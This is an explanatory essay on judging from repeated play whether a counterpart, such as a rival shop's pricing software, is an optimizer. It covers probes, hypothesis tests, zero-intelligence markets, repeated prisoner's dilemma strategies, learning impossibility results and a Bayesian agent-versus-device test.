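# How to tell from repeated play whether a counterpart is optimizing

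## What it means to detect an optimizer from behaviour

Detecting an optimizer from behaviour means judging from a party's actions alone whether it chooses them to serve an aim. The problem arises when an observer can watch a party act many times but cannot look inside it or trust what it says about itself.

Suppose a woman owns an online shop that sells coffee beans and has one rival. She checks the rival's price each morning. Over three months it has moved between €10 and €14 a bag, often dropping a day or two after hers did, and the rival's business seems healthy. The rival, or its software, may be calculating every day which price will earn the most. But it may also just add 30% to the wholesale cost, copy her price from the day before, or set prices on a whim. The difference matters when she tries something new. If she offers a discount, a rival that adds 30% to cost will not respond,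 but one that calculates the most profitable price may start a price war.

An optimizer is a system that selects its actions for their effect on some objective and would change them if the incentives changed. The response to incentives matters most, because a fixed rule can also happen to produce the best action. A rival's 30% markup may happen to earn the highest possible profit, but if the rival would keep it after customers became twice as sensitive to price, it is following a fixed rule. Whoever chose the 30% may well have been optimizing. The definition does not require a mind, though one way to apply it is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

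In game theory, the two shops are playing a repeated game. They face the same choice every round, and each player's payoff depends on what both did. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) uses a notation in which one player picks action i, the other picks action j, and they receive u_O(i, j) and u_L(i, j) respectively in each of T rounds. A strategy specifies an action for every history that could arise. A best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

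A strategy specifies what a player would do after every possible history, so most of it is never observed. Suppose both shops have charged €14 for a year. Each may be keeping its price up for fear that the other would answer a cut with a month at €9, or neither may have looked at the other's prices all year. The record is the same either way, because the difference lies entirely in off-path behaviour, what a party would do in situations that actual play never reached. Passive data, meaning records of play in which the observer changed nothing, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. The owner of one shop can distinguish them with a probe, which means deliberately changing what the rival faces, say by charging €12 for a week, and seeing how it responds. The probe will cost her some margin and may start a price war.

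### Five possible counterparts

The least capable counterpart sets its price at random. The next least capable follows a fixed rule that depends only on cost or the calendar. Repetition separates the two, because the rule gives the same price whenever the same cost and weekday recur, while the random actor's price varies. This test can mislead in two ways. A rule that depends on something the owner cannot see, such as the roaster's invoice, looks random to her. And in some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a capable player wants to be unpredictable.

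Other fixed rules respond to the owner's last move, such as charging ten cents less than she did yesterday. She has evidence of such a rule if the rival's price depends on hers even after she accounts for cost and calendar. This is hard to establish by just watching prices, because a rise in the wholesale price leads both shops to charge more, and the slower one then looks like a follower. If she changes her price on randomly chosen days, the shared cost can no longer explain why the rival's price follows hers.

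A rule that reacts to the last move answers a given move the same way in March and in June, but a learner may answer it differently because it changes its rule in light of past payoffs. So the owner would check whether the rival's response to the same move drifts towards responses that earn it more. For example, if her customers grow loyal and undercutting her stops being profitable, a learner gives it up after some poor weeks. No finite record proves learning, though, since a long enough rule, with an entry for every history that occurred, would reproduce all of the learner's moves. Such a rule is a poor explanation mainly because somebody would have had to write all those entries in advance.

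The most capable counterpart is a planner with an opponent model, which is an internal prediction of what the owner will do. It can act before it has learned anything from experience. Suppose the owner announces that she will match any lower price from 1 June. A planner can stop undercutting her that day, whereas a learner continues until its takings disappoint. A planner may also give up profit now to change what she does later. Stopping on 1 June does not prove that the counterpart is a planner, because a learner that has seen many such announcements may have picked up the habit of stopping. Learners and planners both count as optimizers under the definition above, but the three simpler counterparts do not.

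Research on playing against learning algorithms uses "optimizer" more narrowly. For Mansour and colleagues, the optimizer is a rational utility maximizer, and the "learner" is an opponent it may exploit, which runs an algorithm that keeps regret low (regret is how much more a party would have earned with the best alternative in hindsight). This research shows that by playing one fixed strategy in every round, the optimizer can earn roughly what it would get by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the other side respond as best it can. Against a more robust kind of learner, varying its play gains it essentially nothing more. A fully informed maximizer could therefore leave a record that looks like a fixed rule.

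*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that no efficient algorithm can find a near-optimal strategy against one standard learning method in every game, unless P = NP (which would make a huge class of apparently hard problems easy). Real optimizers will therefore sometimes fall well short of the optimum, and a test that required optimal play would miss them.

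### Tests and their errors

Any of these signs can appear by chance, and a hypothesis test measures how likely that is. The owner's null hypothesis, the explanation she will keep unless the data count heavily against it, is that the rival ignores her. On twenty randomly chosen days she tosses a coin, raises her price on heads and cuts it on tails, and notes whether the rival's next price change goes in the same direction. A rival that ignores her will match the coin about ten times. She decides beforehand to reject the null hypothesis if she sees fifteen or more matches.

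A rival that ignores her reaches fifteen by luck about 2% of the time, which is the test's false positive rate. One that follows her four times in five gets there about 80% of the time, which is the test's power against such a rival. The power drops to 13% against a rival that follows her only three times in five, so a count below fifteen would be weak evidence that a rival ignores her.

Likelihood is the probability of the data under a given explanation. Exactly fifteen matches are about twelve times as probable from a rival that follows four times in five as from one that ignores her. The probability that this rival follows also depends on how common followers are. If only one rival in a hundred follows, then among 10,000 rivals the test will flag about 80 followers and about 205 others, so most of the rivals it flags will not be followers. Even when the test correctly flags a follower,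 it shows only that the rival reacts, because it would flag a rule that copies her price as surely as a planner.

Her null hypothesis is that the property she is looking for is absent. Some methods instead start by assuming it is present. In revealed-preference tests, economists assume that a consumer maximizes something, then search the purchases for choices that no consistent preferences could explain. Hammond (2012) explains that the economist Hal Varian proposed a version that assumes no particular form for those preferences, because even a rational consumer can easily fail a test that assumes one.

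When data are thin, a test will rarely reject its null hypothesis, so the result depends on which null was chosen. A revealed-preference test takes optimization as the null. With few purchases, or prices that barely move, almost anybody passes, including people who choose at random. It therefore helps to know how often random choosers would pass, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how a 1962 model of random choice entered the experimental literature on demand. If the null is instead the absence of optimization, thin data can leave an optimizer undetected. The same short record can be "consistent with optimization" by one method and "no evidence of optimization" by another, without contradiction.

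### Why good outcomes are weak evidence

The owner might argue that her rival must be optimizing because it does so well. The economist Gary Becker's 1962 model shows one flaw in such arguments. Becker asked whether the law of demand, that people buy less of a thing when its price rises, depends on buyers being rational. He considered two kinds of irrational household (described in Peck 2004). One tries to keep doing what it did before, and the other picks at random from what it can afford.

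Random choice is enough to produce the law of demand. In an illustration from the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, a household has $10 and spends a random share α of it on good A, so at price p it buys 10α/p units. If all shares are equally likely, the average share is one half, and such households buy an average of one unit each at $5 and half a unit at $10. More generally, Peck (2006) gives mean demand as ᾱI/p, where I is income and ᾱ is the mean share. This is the same demand as that of a utility maximizer with Cobb-Douglas preferences, who spends a constant share of income on each good. A falling demand curve is about as likely from random buyers as from rational ones, so it cannot be used to tell them apart, as Becker himself concluded.

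Israel Kirzner, another economist, replied that the model still involved rationality. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts the exchange. Becker's consumers take prices as given, but Kirzner argued that not everyone in a market can do that, so at least some people must be acting purposefully. An article on the economics site Econlib adds that Becker's defence works only where the constraint directly removes options. Both points apply to the coffee seller, because her rival sets its own price and no budget line forces that price down when hers falls.

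Becker's result is also about averages. Suppose a household randomly picks a new share of its budget to spend on a good each week, and the price rises from $5 one week to $10 the next. The household buys more at $10 whenever the new share is over twice the old one, which happens a quarter of the time. A maximizer with stable Cobb-Douglas preferences never does this. Data on individual households can therefore reveal random choice that doesn't show up in the market demand curve.

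In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) studied a market in which programs chose their prices at random. Six buyers and six sellers traded in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade takes place as soon as a bid and an ask meet. Each buyer had a private value for every unit, and each seller had a private cost. In one version, the programs drew bids and asks from the whole range up to 200. In the other, they drew only prices at which they could not lose money, so buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Graduate business students traded in the same markets for comparison.

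The measure was allocative efficiency, the traders' total profit as a share of the most they could have made together. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) reports averages of 78.3% for the unconstrained programs, 98.7% for the programs that could not make a loss, and 97.6% for the humans. The strategy with the highest average was one line of code, with no memory and no learning. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that he and Gode were convinced the result came from a bug and spent months looking for it.

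A ban on losses does not produce such efficiency by itself. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, describes a market in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers' five units cost 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the units are paired in that order, nobody loses, but the total gain is 5 out of a possible 15. The double auction makes this pairing unlikely. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand at any moment, and buyers with high values tend to bid high even when they bid at random, so the most valuable trades tend to happen first.

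Gode and Sunder credited the result to the market's rules, treating the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it, because the organizers do not know what a good is worth to a buyer and cannot stop her from bringing more money than that. The trader herself has to refuse losing trades, which is a modest form of rationality. Tubaro reaches a similar conclusion. The objection is sound, and it weakens the finding from "no rationality needed" to "no maximization needed". Even the weaker finding means that a good outcome does not show that the traders are optimizing.

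The efficiency also depends on the set-up. In the original model, a trader whose offer fails draws another number. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without these redraws, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, while learning helps a good deal. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed that average prices among random traders can miss the equilibrium price, where supply meets demand, when the supply and demand curves are not symmetric. Adding simple learning brought their programs closer to the human data.

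Price variation can distinguish random traders from adaptive ones when efficiency does not. Gjerstad and Shachat put the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period at 8.53 for random traders who avoid losses, 1.70 for humans, and 1.74 for a simple program that estimates from past trades which offers will succeed, then picks the most profitable. The last two figures are too close to distinguish people from the program. Change over time also helps. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, notes that human traders' profits drifted weakly towards their predicted equilibrium levels from day to day, while those of the random programs showed no such drift.

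## Telling strategies apart in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two shops are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by undercutting the other, but both would earn less if both did it than if neither did. Keeping the price up is cooperating, and cutting it is defecting. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) uses the payoffs below, with the observer's payoff listed first.

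| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Observer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Observer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns one more point than cooperating, whatever the counterpart does. In a repeated game, defecting can lose more points than it gains, because the counterpart may respond later. The always-cooperate strategy never responds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the observer's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the observer first defects, then defects forever.

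Against an observer who always cooperates, all three strategies cooperate in every round, so their records are identical however long the game lasts. Now suppose the observer defects once, in round 4, and then goes back to cooperating (C is cooperate, D is defect):

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | C | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
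| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

The counterpart still cooperates in round 4, because both players move at the same time. In round 5, tit-for-tat and grim trigger defect, while always cooperate keeps cooperating. Because the observer cooperates again in round 5, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation in round 6, while grim trigger continues to defect.

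This probe earns the observer an extra point against always cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, the observer gains one point in round 4 and loses two in round 5, for a net loss of one. Against grim trigger, the observer loses another two points in round 6, and from then on can do no better than defect for 1 point a round instead of 2. The observer's total over 100 rounds is then 103 points, compared with 200 for steady cooperation.

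The observer loses fewer points by probing when the game is likely to end soon. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) describes an experiment in which each round had a three-in-four chance of leading to another. With the payoffs above, probing in such a game would lower the observer's score on average by about 3.3 points against grim trigger and half a point against tit-for-tat. But a short game also leaves the observer less time to use what the probe reveals.

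The probe identifies the strategy only because there were three candidates. Gill and Rosokha's participants could choose among ten strategies. One of them, two-tits-for-tat, answers each defection with two of its own, so it would match grim trigger in rounds 5 and 6 and differ only in round 7. A lenient form of grim trigger ignores the first defection, so it would look like always cooperate. No finite record can prove that a counterpart is playing grim trigger, because one that has punished the observer in every round so far may be following a rule that forgives in the next.

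### What a record of play leaves open

A record of play shows only how a strategy responds to the moves the observer actually made. In a ten-round game, a counterpart that never randomizes needs a move for every sequence of moves the observer could have made before each round. There is one such sequence before the first round (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third, and so on up to 512 before the tenth, for a total of 1,023. One game reveals the counterpart's response to ten of them. Each of the other 1,013 responses could be cooperation or defection, so 2^1013 strategies fit the record. More games against the same strategy help only if the observer plays differently in them, which is also why some researchers force price cuts on pricing programs instead of just watching them.

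Researchers usually limit the candidates by assuming that a player uses one strategy from a short list and sticks to it. But people may switch strategies while they are still learning the game. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (2022) points out that the literature does not establish how many rounds people need before they settle on a strategy. Some earlier experiments averaged fewer than five rounds, while the experiment in this paper ran for 100.

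Gill and Rosokha avoided having to infer strategies from actions. Before each of 25 repeated games, their 394 students picked a strategy from the menu of ten, and the computer played it for them. The choice of strategy still did not reveal how a student had reasoned. The researchers were studying level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, and a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players. One student may choose always to defect because she expects the others to choose at random, and another because she expects them always to defect. Gill and Rosokha could tell the two apart only because they had also asked the students what they expected others to choose. An observer who sees only actions cannot do this, and even a complete strategy, including off-path behaviour, could come from calculation, imitation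 or confusion.

### How many observations it takes

The amount of data an observer needs depends on the kind of strategy. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models work out hidden rules by experiment and gives counts for three kinds of opponent.

A periodic strategy repeats a fixed sequence of moves whatever the observer does, so passive data are enough to identify it. If the sequence has P moves, this takes P + 1 rounds, P to see the sequence and one to confirm that it starts again. For example, a counterpart that cooperates six times, defects once and then starts over has a period of 7, so identifying it takes eight rounds. This count assumes that the observer knows the period. An observer who doesn't would take this counterpart for an unconditional cooperator for the first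 six rounds. If the observer knows only that the period is at most 7, twelve rounds are enough to identify any such sequence.

A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its move and, together with the observer's move, its next state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. A machine with S states has S × |A| transitions to check, where |A| is the number of moves open to the observer, and Yin and colleagues say the number of queries is proportional to this product. Tit-for-tat has four transitions, and the observer can check them all by playing C, D, D, C and watching what follows each move. A machine with ten states would have 20 transitions.

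The automaton count assumes that the machine does not randomize and that the observer chooses each move based on earlier responses. Passive data may never cover most of the machine. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger each use only one of their four transitions against a player who always cooperates. For some machines, the count is far too low even when the observer chooses moves well. For example, a counterpart might cooperate until the observer plays one particular sequence of ten moves, then defect forever. This strategy needs only eleven states, which would suggest about 22 queries. But each round completes only one of the 1,024 possible sequences, so the observer may need more than a thousand rounds to find the right one.

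Identification can also take a lot of memory. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, constructs a machine that beats every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds of a simple guessing game. It first identifies its opponent, then plays optimally against it. The construction uses 2^n times a polynomial in n states, which shows only that this much memory is sufficient.

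If a strategy picks its moves at random with fixed probabilities, the observer can only estimate those probabilities. The number of rounds needed is proportional to |A| log(|A|/δ)/ε², where |A| is now the number of moves open to the counterpart, ε is the error the observer will accept, and δ is the chance of a larger error. With two moves, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the expression comes to about 740, times an unspecified constant. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives 185 rounds for the same case, with no unknown constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples both numbers. The count assumes that the probabilities never change and that each move is independent of earlier ones, so it does not apply to a counterpart that learns.

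### Partners that adapt

In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked whether any learning method can reliably cooperate with a partner that may also be adapting. They call the learner Alice and the partner Bob. Alice knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. She aims for a long-run average payoff as high as she would have earned by playing the best fixed action from the start, given how Bob would have responded to it.

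That allowance matters because ordinary regret treats the other player's moves as fixed. Someone who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 2 a round and has an ordinary regret of 1 a round, since defecting against the same moves would have earned 3. But tit-for-tat would have answered defection with defection, so constant defection would have earned 3 in the first round and 1 in each round after that.

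Alice can fail against a grim trigger strategy. Suppose she earns 2 when she and Bob both choose their first action or both choose their second, and 0 when one chooses the first and the other the second. Bob also has a third action that gives her 1 whatever she does. He has settled on either the first or the second action, and if Alice ever plays the other one, he switches to the third forever. Alice has to guess on her first move, and if she guesses wrong, she earns a point less in nearly every round from then on. The best she can do is toss a coin, which earns her 1.5 on average instead of 2.

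Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out such unforgiving partners. They assume that, whatever has happened so far, if Alice settles on an action for good, her long-run average payoff will be the same as if she had played it from the beginning. They prove that she still has no guarantee of success, using a game with N actions in which Alice earns 1 if she and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise.

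1. Bob starts by choosing at random. Every action then earns Alice 1/N on average, and she learns nothing about what he will do later.
2. Suppose Alice's method always settles on one action in the end. Bob knows her method, so he can work out a round by which she has almost certainly settled, and an action on which she has at most a 1/N chance of settling. After that round he plays this action whenever she has just played it, and otherwise continues to choose at random. Had she played it from the start, she would have averaged 1. She has probably settled on another action and averages 1/N.
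3. Suppose instead that Alice never stops switching. Each time she takes up an action, Bob works out how long she is likely to keep it. He chooses at random until she has very probably moved on, and matches her only if she is still there. Any action would have earned her an average of 1 if she had stayed with it, but she is unlikely ever to stay long enough to find out.
4. Some methods settle with a certain probability and otherwise go on switching. Bob then uses whichever of his two strategies costs Alice more. Her average falls short by at least ½((N − 2)/N − δ)², where Bob can make δ as small as he likes. With ten actions, that is about 0.32 points a round out of a possible 1.

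Alice fails because the Bob she meets looks just like a partner who chooses at random. He would behave differently only in situations that her method never reaches.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that the game never ends and that Bob designs his strategy with full knowledge of Alice's method. In step 4, Bob may need a strategy that no computer could carry out, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed against every computable partner that forgives. The theorem rules out a guarantee against all partners, but Alice may still do well against most of those she meets.

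Alice can have a guarantee if a trial of some fixed length always shows how well an action will do in the long run. Many ordinary learners don't meet this condition. For example, if Bob uses fictitious play, he chooses the best response to how often Alice has played each action so far. If she has played her first action 1,000 times, she needs to play her second about 1,000 times before he changes his response, so the longer they have played, the longer her trial must be. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts only when he expects to gain by it, or reasons only a few levels deep. They leave methods for such partners to future work.

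In a 2024 follow-up, Loftin and colleagues give the learner records of potential partners playing one another. They assume that these partners keep their regret low, and that any two of them do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. The learner can then imitate one of the partners until play reaches such an outcome, then commit to a strategy that gives a low-regret partner no reason to move to anything worse. This takes far fewer records than imitating a partner for the whole game, which requires a number that grows exponentially with the game's length. Without records, the learner may fail because the partners may rely on an arbitrary convention, such as an opening series of moves they use to recognize one another.

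### Opponents that are perfectly rational

Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games, an opponent who simply does what is best for herself is no easier to predict than Bob, with his peculiar strategy in the proof. In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day. Each shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match, while B wins if they differ. The loser buys the winner a prize that depends on the outcome, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

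Suppose A predicts that B will show tails, and so shows tails for certain. If B is good at predicting, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Any pair of predictions that leads both players to definite moves fails in the same way. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomizes, and a rational player randomizes only when both moves are worth exactly the same to her. If B expects A to show heads with probability 0.127, her utilities u would have to satisfy

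0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake).

The left side is the payoff B expects from showing heads, and the right side is the payoff she expects from showing tails. If her tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the two sides are equal with probability zero. Only finitely many histories, and therefore finitely many predictions, are possible by any given day, so the probability stays at zero throughout the game. So every day at least one player predicts badly.

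This argument assumes that the players care only about today's prize. Foster and Young prove that the conclusion also holds for patient players, although patience might seem to allow conditional patterns that involve no randomizing and that the other side could learn. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can secure about zero by tossing a coin, so neither could expect to win much if both predicted well. But a player who made a predictable move would give the other a large gain. Both would therefore have to randomize for many days in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero.

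The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, with small random changes to the payoffs, in which every equilibrium uses every move with some probability. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game. The theorem also assumes that each player knows only the changes to their own payoffs, and that both players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions.

Although the players cannot predict each other's moves, an outside observer may find regularities in them. If both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, the share of heads approaches its equilibrium value in the long run, so an observer could learn how often a player shows heads without being able to predict her next move.

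The players can also learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy that the other actually uses. Kalai and Lehrer proved this in 1993 and called the condition a grain of truth. Nachbar objected that such beliefs are hard to find. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. The best response to that belief is nearly always a definite move, heads in some rounds and tails in others, so neither player behaves in a way the other believes possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoids this problem with beliefs that cover all probabilistic Turing machines (a general model of programs that can toss coins), and explains why neither Nachbar's argument nor Foster and Young's applies. This shows that such beliefs can exist, but is little help to an observer with a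 few hundred rounds of data.

### Choosing a strategy while the opponent learns

A player may not need to predict her opponent if she can find a strategy that beats it. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, consider a player who tries out strategies in practice games, stops when she likes, and then either selects one strategy for the next game or abstains. The opponent learns from the practice games too. In one example, the two sides take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Each of the player's strategies wins only if the opponent makes a mistake at a particular position, and the opponent becomes less likely to make that mistake each time it reaches the position. The player's record of wins therefore overstates her chances in the next game.

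Lyu and Xu set two requirements. First, the probability that the player selects a strategy whose chance of winning the next game has fallen below a target q must be at most ε. Second, if some strategy's chance of winning starts above q by a margin Δ, and the opponent erodes that chance slowly enough, the player must have a probability of at least 1 − ε of selecting, within a set number of games, a strategy that still meets the target.

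To meet both requirements, the player's stopping time has to depend on something random that the opponent cannot see. If it depends only on wins and losses, the opponent sees the same results, so it can tell when the player is about to stop and can correct its own weakness just before the game that counts. Playing more practice games does not help, because each one gives the opponent another chance to change. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to select or abstain does not help either.

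Under a rule called SPAR, the player draws a secret number between 0 and 1 at the start and keeps a running total. The total rises as evidence grows that the strategy beats the target, but by no more than ε per game. The player selects the strategy when the total reaches the secret number, and is therefore unlikely to stop at exactly the game the opponent picks for its correction, whichever game that is.

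The number of practice games is on the order of q(1 − q)/(εΔ²). For a target of 60%, a strategy that starts at 65% and a tolerance of 5%, this gives 1,920 games. If the player needed protection only against opponents that never change, log(1/ε) would replace 1/ε and the number would fall to about 290. These figures are rough, since Lyu and Xu's proven bounds for the adaptive case run from 120 to 102,400 games.

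The opponent must also adapt slowly. In the same example, if the player sees only wins and losses, no procedure can meet both requirements when the opponent can cut the strategy's chance of winning by more than about 0.04 percentage points per game. SPAR's guarantee against bad selections also assumes that a strategy that drops below the target stays below it while the player keeps using it.

Lyu and Xu simulated opponents that changed gradually or in a few steps, with budgets of 96,000 games or more. After a screening stage to find a promising strategy, SPAR selected correctly in 94.5% to 97.1% of runs. A standard likelihood-ratio test selected correctly in 53.3% of runs when the opponent reacted to the player's wins.

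The procedure did much worse against an opponent that learned quickly. Lyu and Xu tested it on recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that modelled how each person tended to move from one round to the next. They replayed the matches from round 100 on, with the procedure choosing the person's moves. With 80 rounds and a target of 55%, it selected correctly in 8.81% of replays, compared with 4.76% for the likelihood-ratio test. With 200 rounds, it selected correctly in only 1.55%, because its first screening took 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot time to learn the strategy. Since the procedure keeps bad selections to 5%, it must have abstained in at least 86% of the 80-round replays.

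## A Bayesian test of whether a system is an agent or a device

Many strategies can fit the same record of play, but some descriptions of a system predict its behaviour much better than others. Someone who takes what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance works out what a rational agent ought to believe and want in the system's situation, and predicts that the system will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, in which behaviour is predicted from what the system is made of and the laws of physics. In his view, ascribing beliefs and wants to a system makes sense when it helps to predict what the system will do.

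*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

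Orseau and his co-authors turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A device description gives a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent description gives the function that the system optimizes. An observer can describe any system either way, so the question is which kind of description makes the observed actions more probable. If both kinds start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

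P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

M_g is the average probability of the actions across all the agent descriptions under consideration, weighted by each description's prior probability, and M_d is the same average for devices. Starting with even odds between agent and device is a convention. An observer who thought that only one system in a hundred was an agent would divide the resulting odds of an agent by 99.

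### Agents and devices in a grid

In the paper's experiments, the system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move based only on its last move and what is in the cell straight ahead. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each. Averaging over all rules, including those that randomize, the probability that the triangle makes a certain move in a given situation is (n + 1)/(N + 4), where N is the number of times it has been in that situation and n is the number of those times it made that move.

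An agent wants to reach one of four balloons, each with a prior probability of 1/4. The observer treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If k of the agent's first t moves lay on a shortest route to the balloon, the next move does so with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). Moves on a shortest route share this probability, and the other moves share the rest.

For example, suppose the triangle starts in the middle of an open 17-by-17 grid with a balloon in each corner and makes twelve moves. The observer also knows the move before those twelve, which fits each pattern below.

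| Route | Probability if a device | Probability if an agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, down, left, three times over | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 49 million | 0.3% |
| Up, right, six times over | 1 in 7,056 | 1 in 106,000 | 6% |
| Right, up, up, right, up, up, up, right, right, right, up, right | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 106,000 | 96% |

The zigzag and the irregular route end on the same square, and both are as short as possible, so they are equally probable for an agent. But a rule predicts the zigzag better, because the triangle always goes right after going up, and up after going right. Each of these situations occurs six times, and the six moves that follow have a combined probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9 = 1/84 for a device. All twelve moves therefore have a probability of 1/84 × 1/84 = 1/7,056. On the irregular route, the triangle goes up half the time and right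 half the time in each situation, so rules do little to predict it. An optimizer whose best actions happen to form a simple pattern will therefore look like a device.

Because the error rate can be as high as 100%, an agent that wants the lower left balloon and gets every move wrong fits these two routes as well as one that wants the upper right balloon and gets every move right. Each accounts for about half of the agent's probability for the routes.

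Orseau and colleagues tested six kinds of behaviour. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a higher probability, and a difference of 6.9 means odds of about a thousand to one.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
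| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The triangle that took 66 steps was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and few rules would have led there. The triangle that changed its goal was classified as an agent only because the researchers let the agent description switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without switching, the agent description scored 92.1 and the device description scored much better. The random mover was classified as a device with 92% probability, although neither description suited it. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than both.

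The result also depends on which goals are on the list. The triangle that turned at walls might have passed for an agent if "stay near a wall" had been a fifth goal. Orseau and colleagues generalize the test to every computable rule and every computable goal, with a prior probability that halves for each extra bit needed to write the rule or goal down. But a rule may itself contain a planning program and a goal. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device by adding the fixed number of bits needed to write the planning program, and the evidence for "agent" can never exceed that number. Penalizing devices for computing time as well removes this limit, but may make everything look like an agent, so the researchers suggest penalizing goals more heavily too. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on what the observer knows and assumes.

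### Testing whether a system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this approach. If a system makes only one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for mentioning a goal to shorten it. A system may also do the best thing by accident. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

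*Discovering Agents* proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This nearly matches the definition of an optimizer. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose and a 25% chance of ending up on the other. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time.

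If the cheese is usually on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that turns right out of habit will both go right, and even a year of watching would not tell them apart. An experimenter could separate them by making the floor so slippery that a mouse ends up on the side opposite the one it chose 75% of the time. Going left would then get the cheese 70% of the time, and only the mouse that wants cheese would switch. Putting the cheese mostly on the left would also work, but making both changes at once would not, because going right would again be best.

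The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If it learns only from past trials, the floor must stay slippery for many trials, because even a capable mouse would not change its behavior after just one. Similarly, if a shop owner cuts her price for one afternoon, a rival who checks prices weekly may miss the cut.

The mouse might also change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to the cheese. For example, wet ice might chill its feet and make it veer left. To check, the experimenter makes the floor slippery again but places the mouse on a random square, regardless of what it does. If it still veers left, it isn't doing so to get the cheese. A similar test shows whether the mouse values its position for its own sake. The experimenter gives it cheese wherever it ends up, and if it then stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

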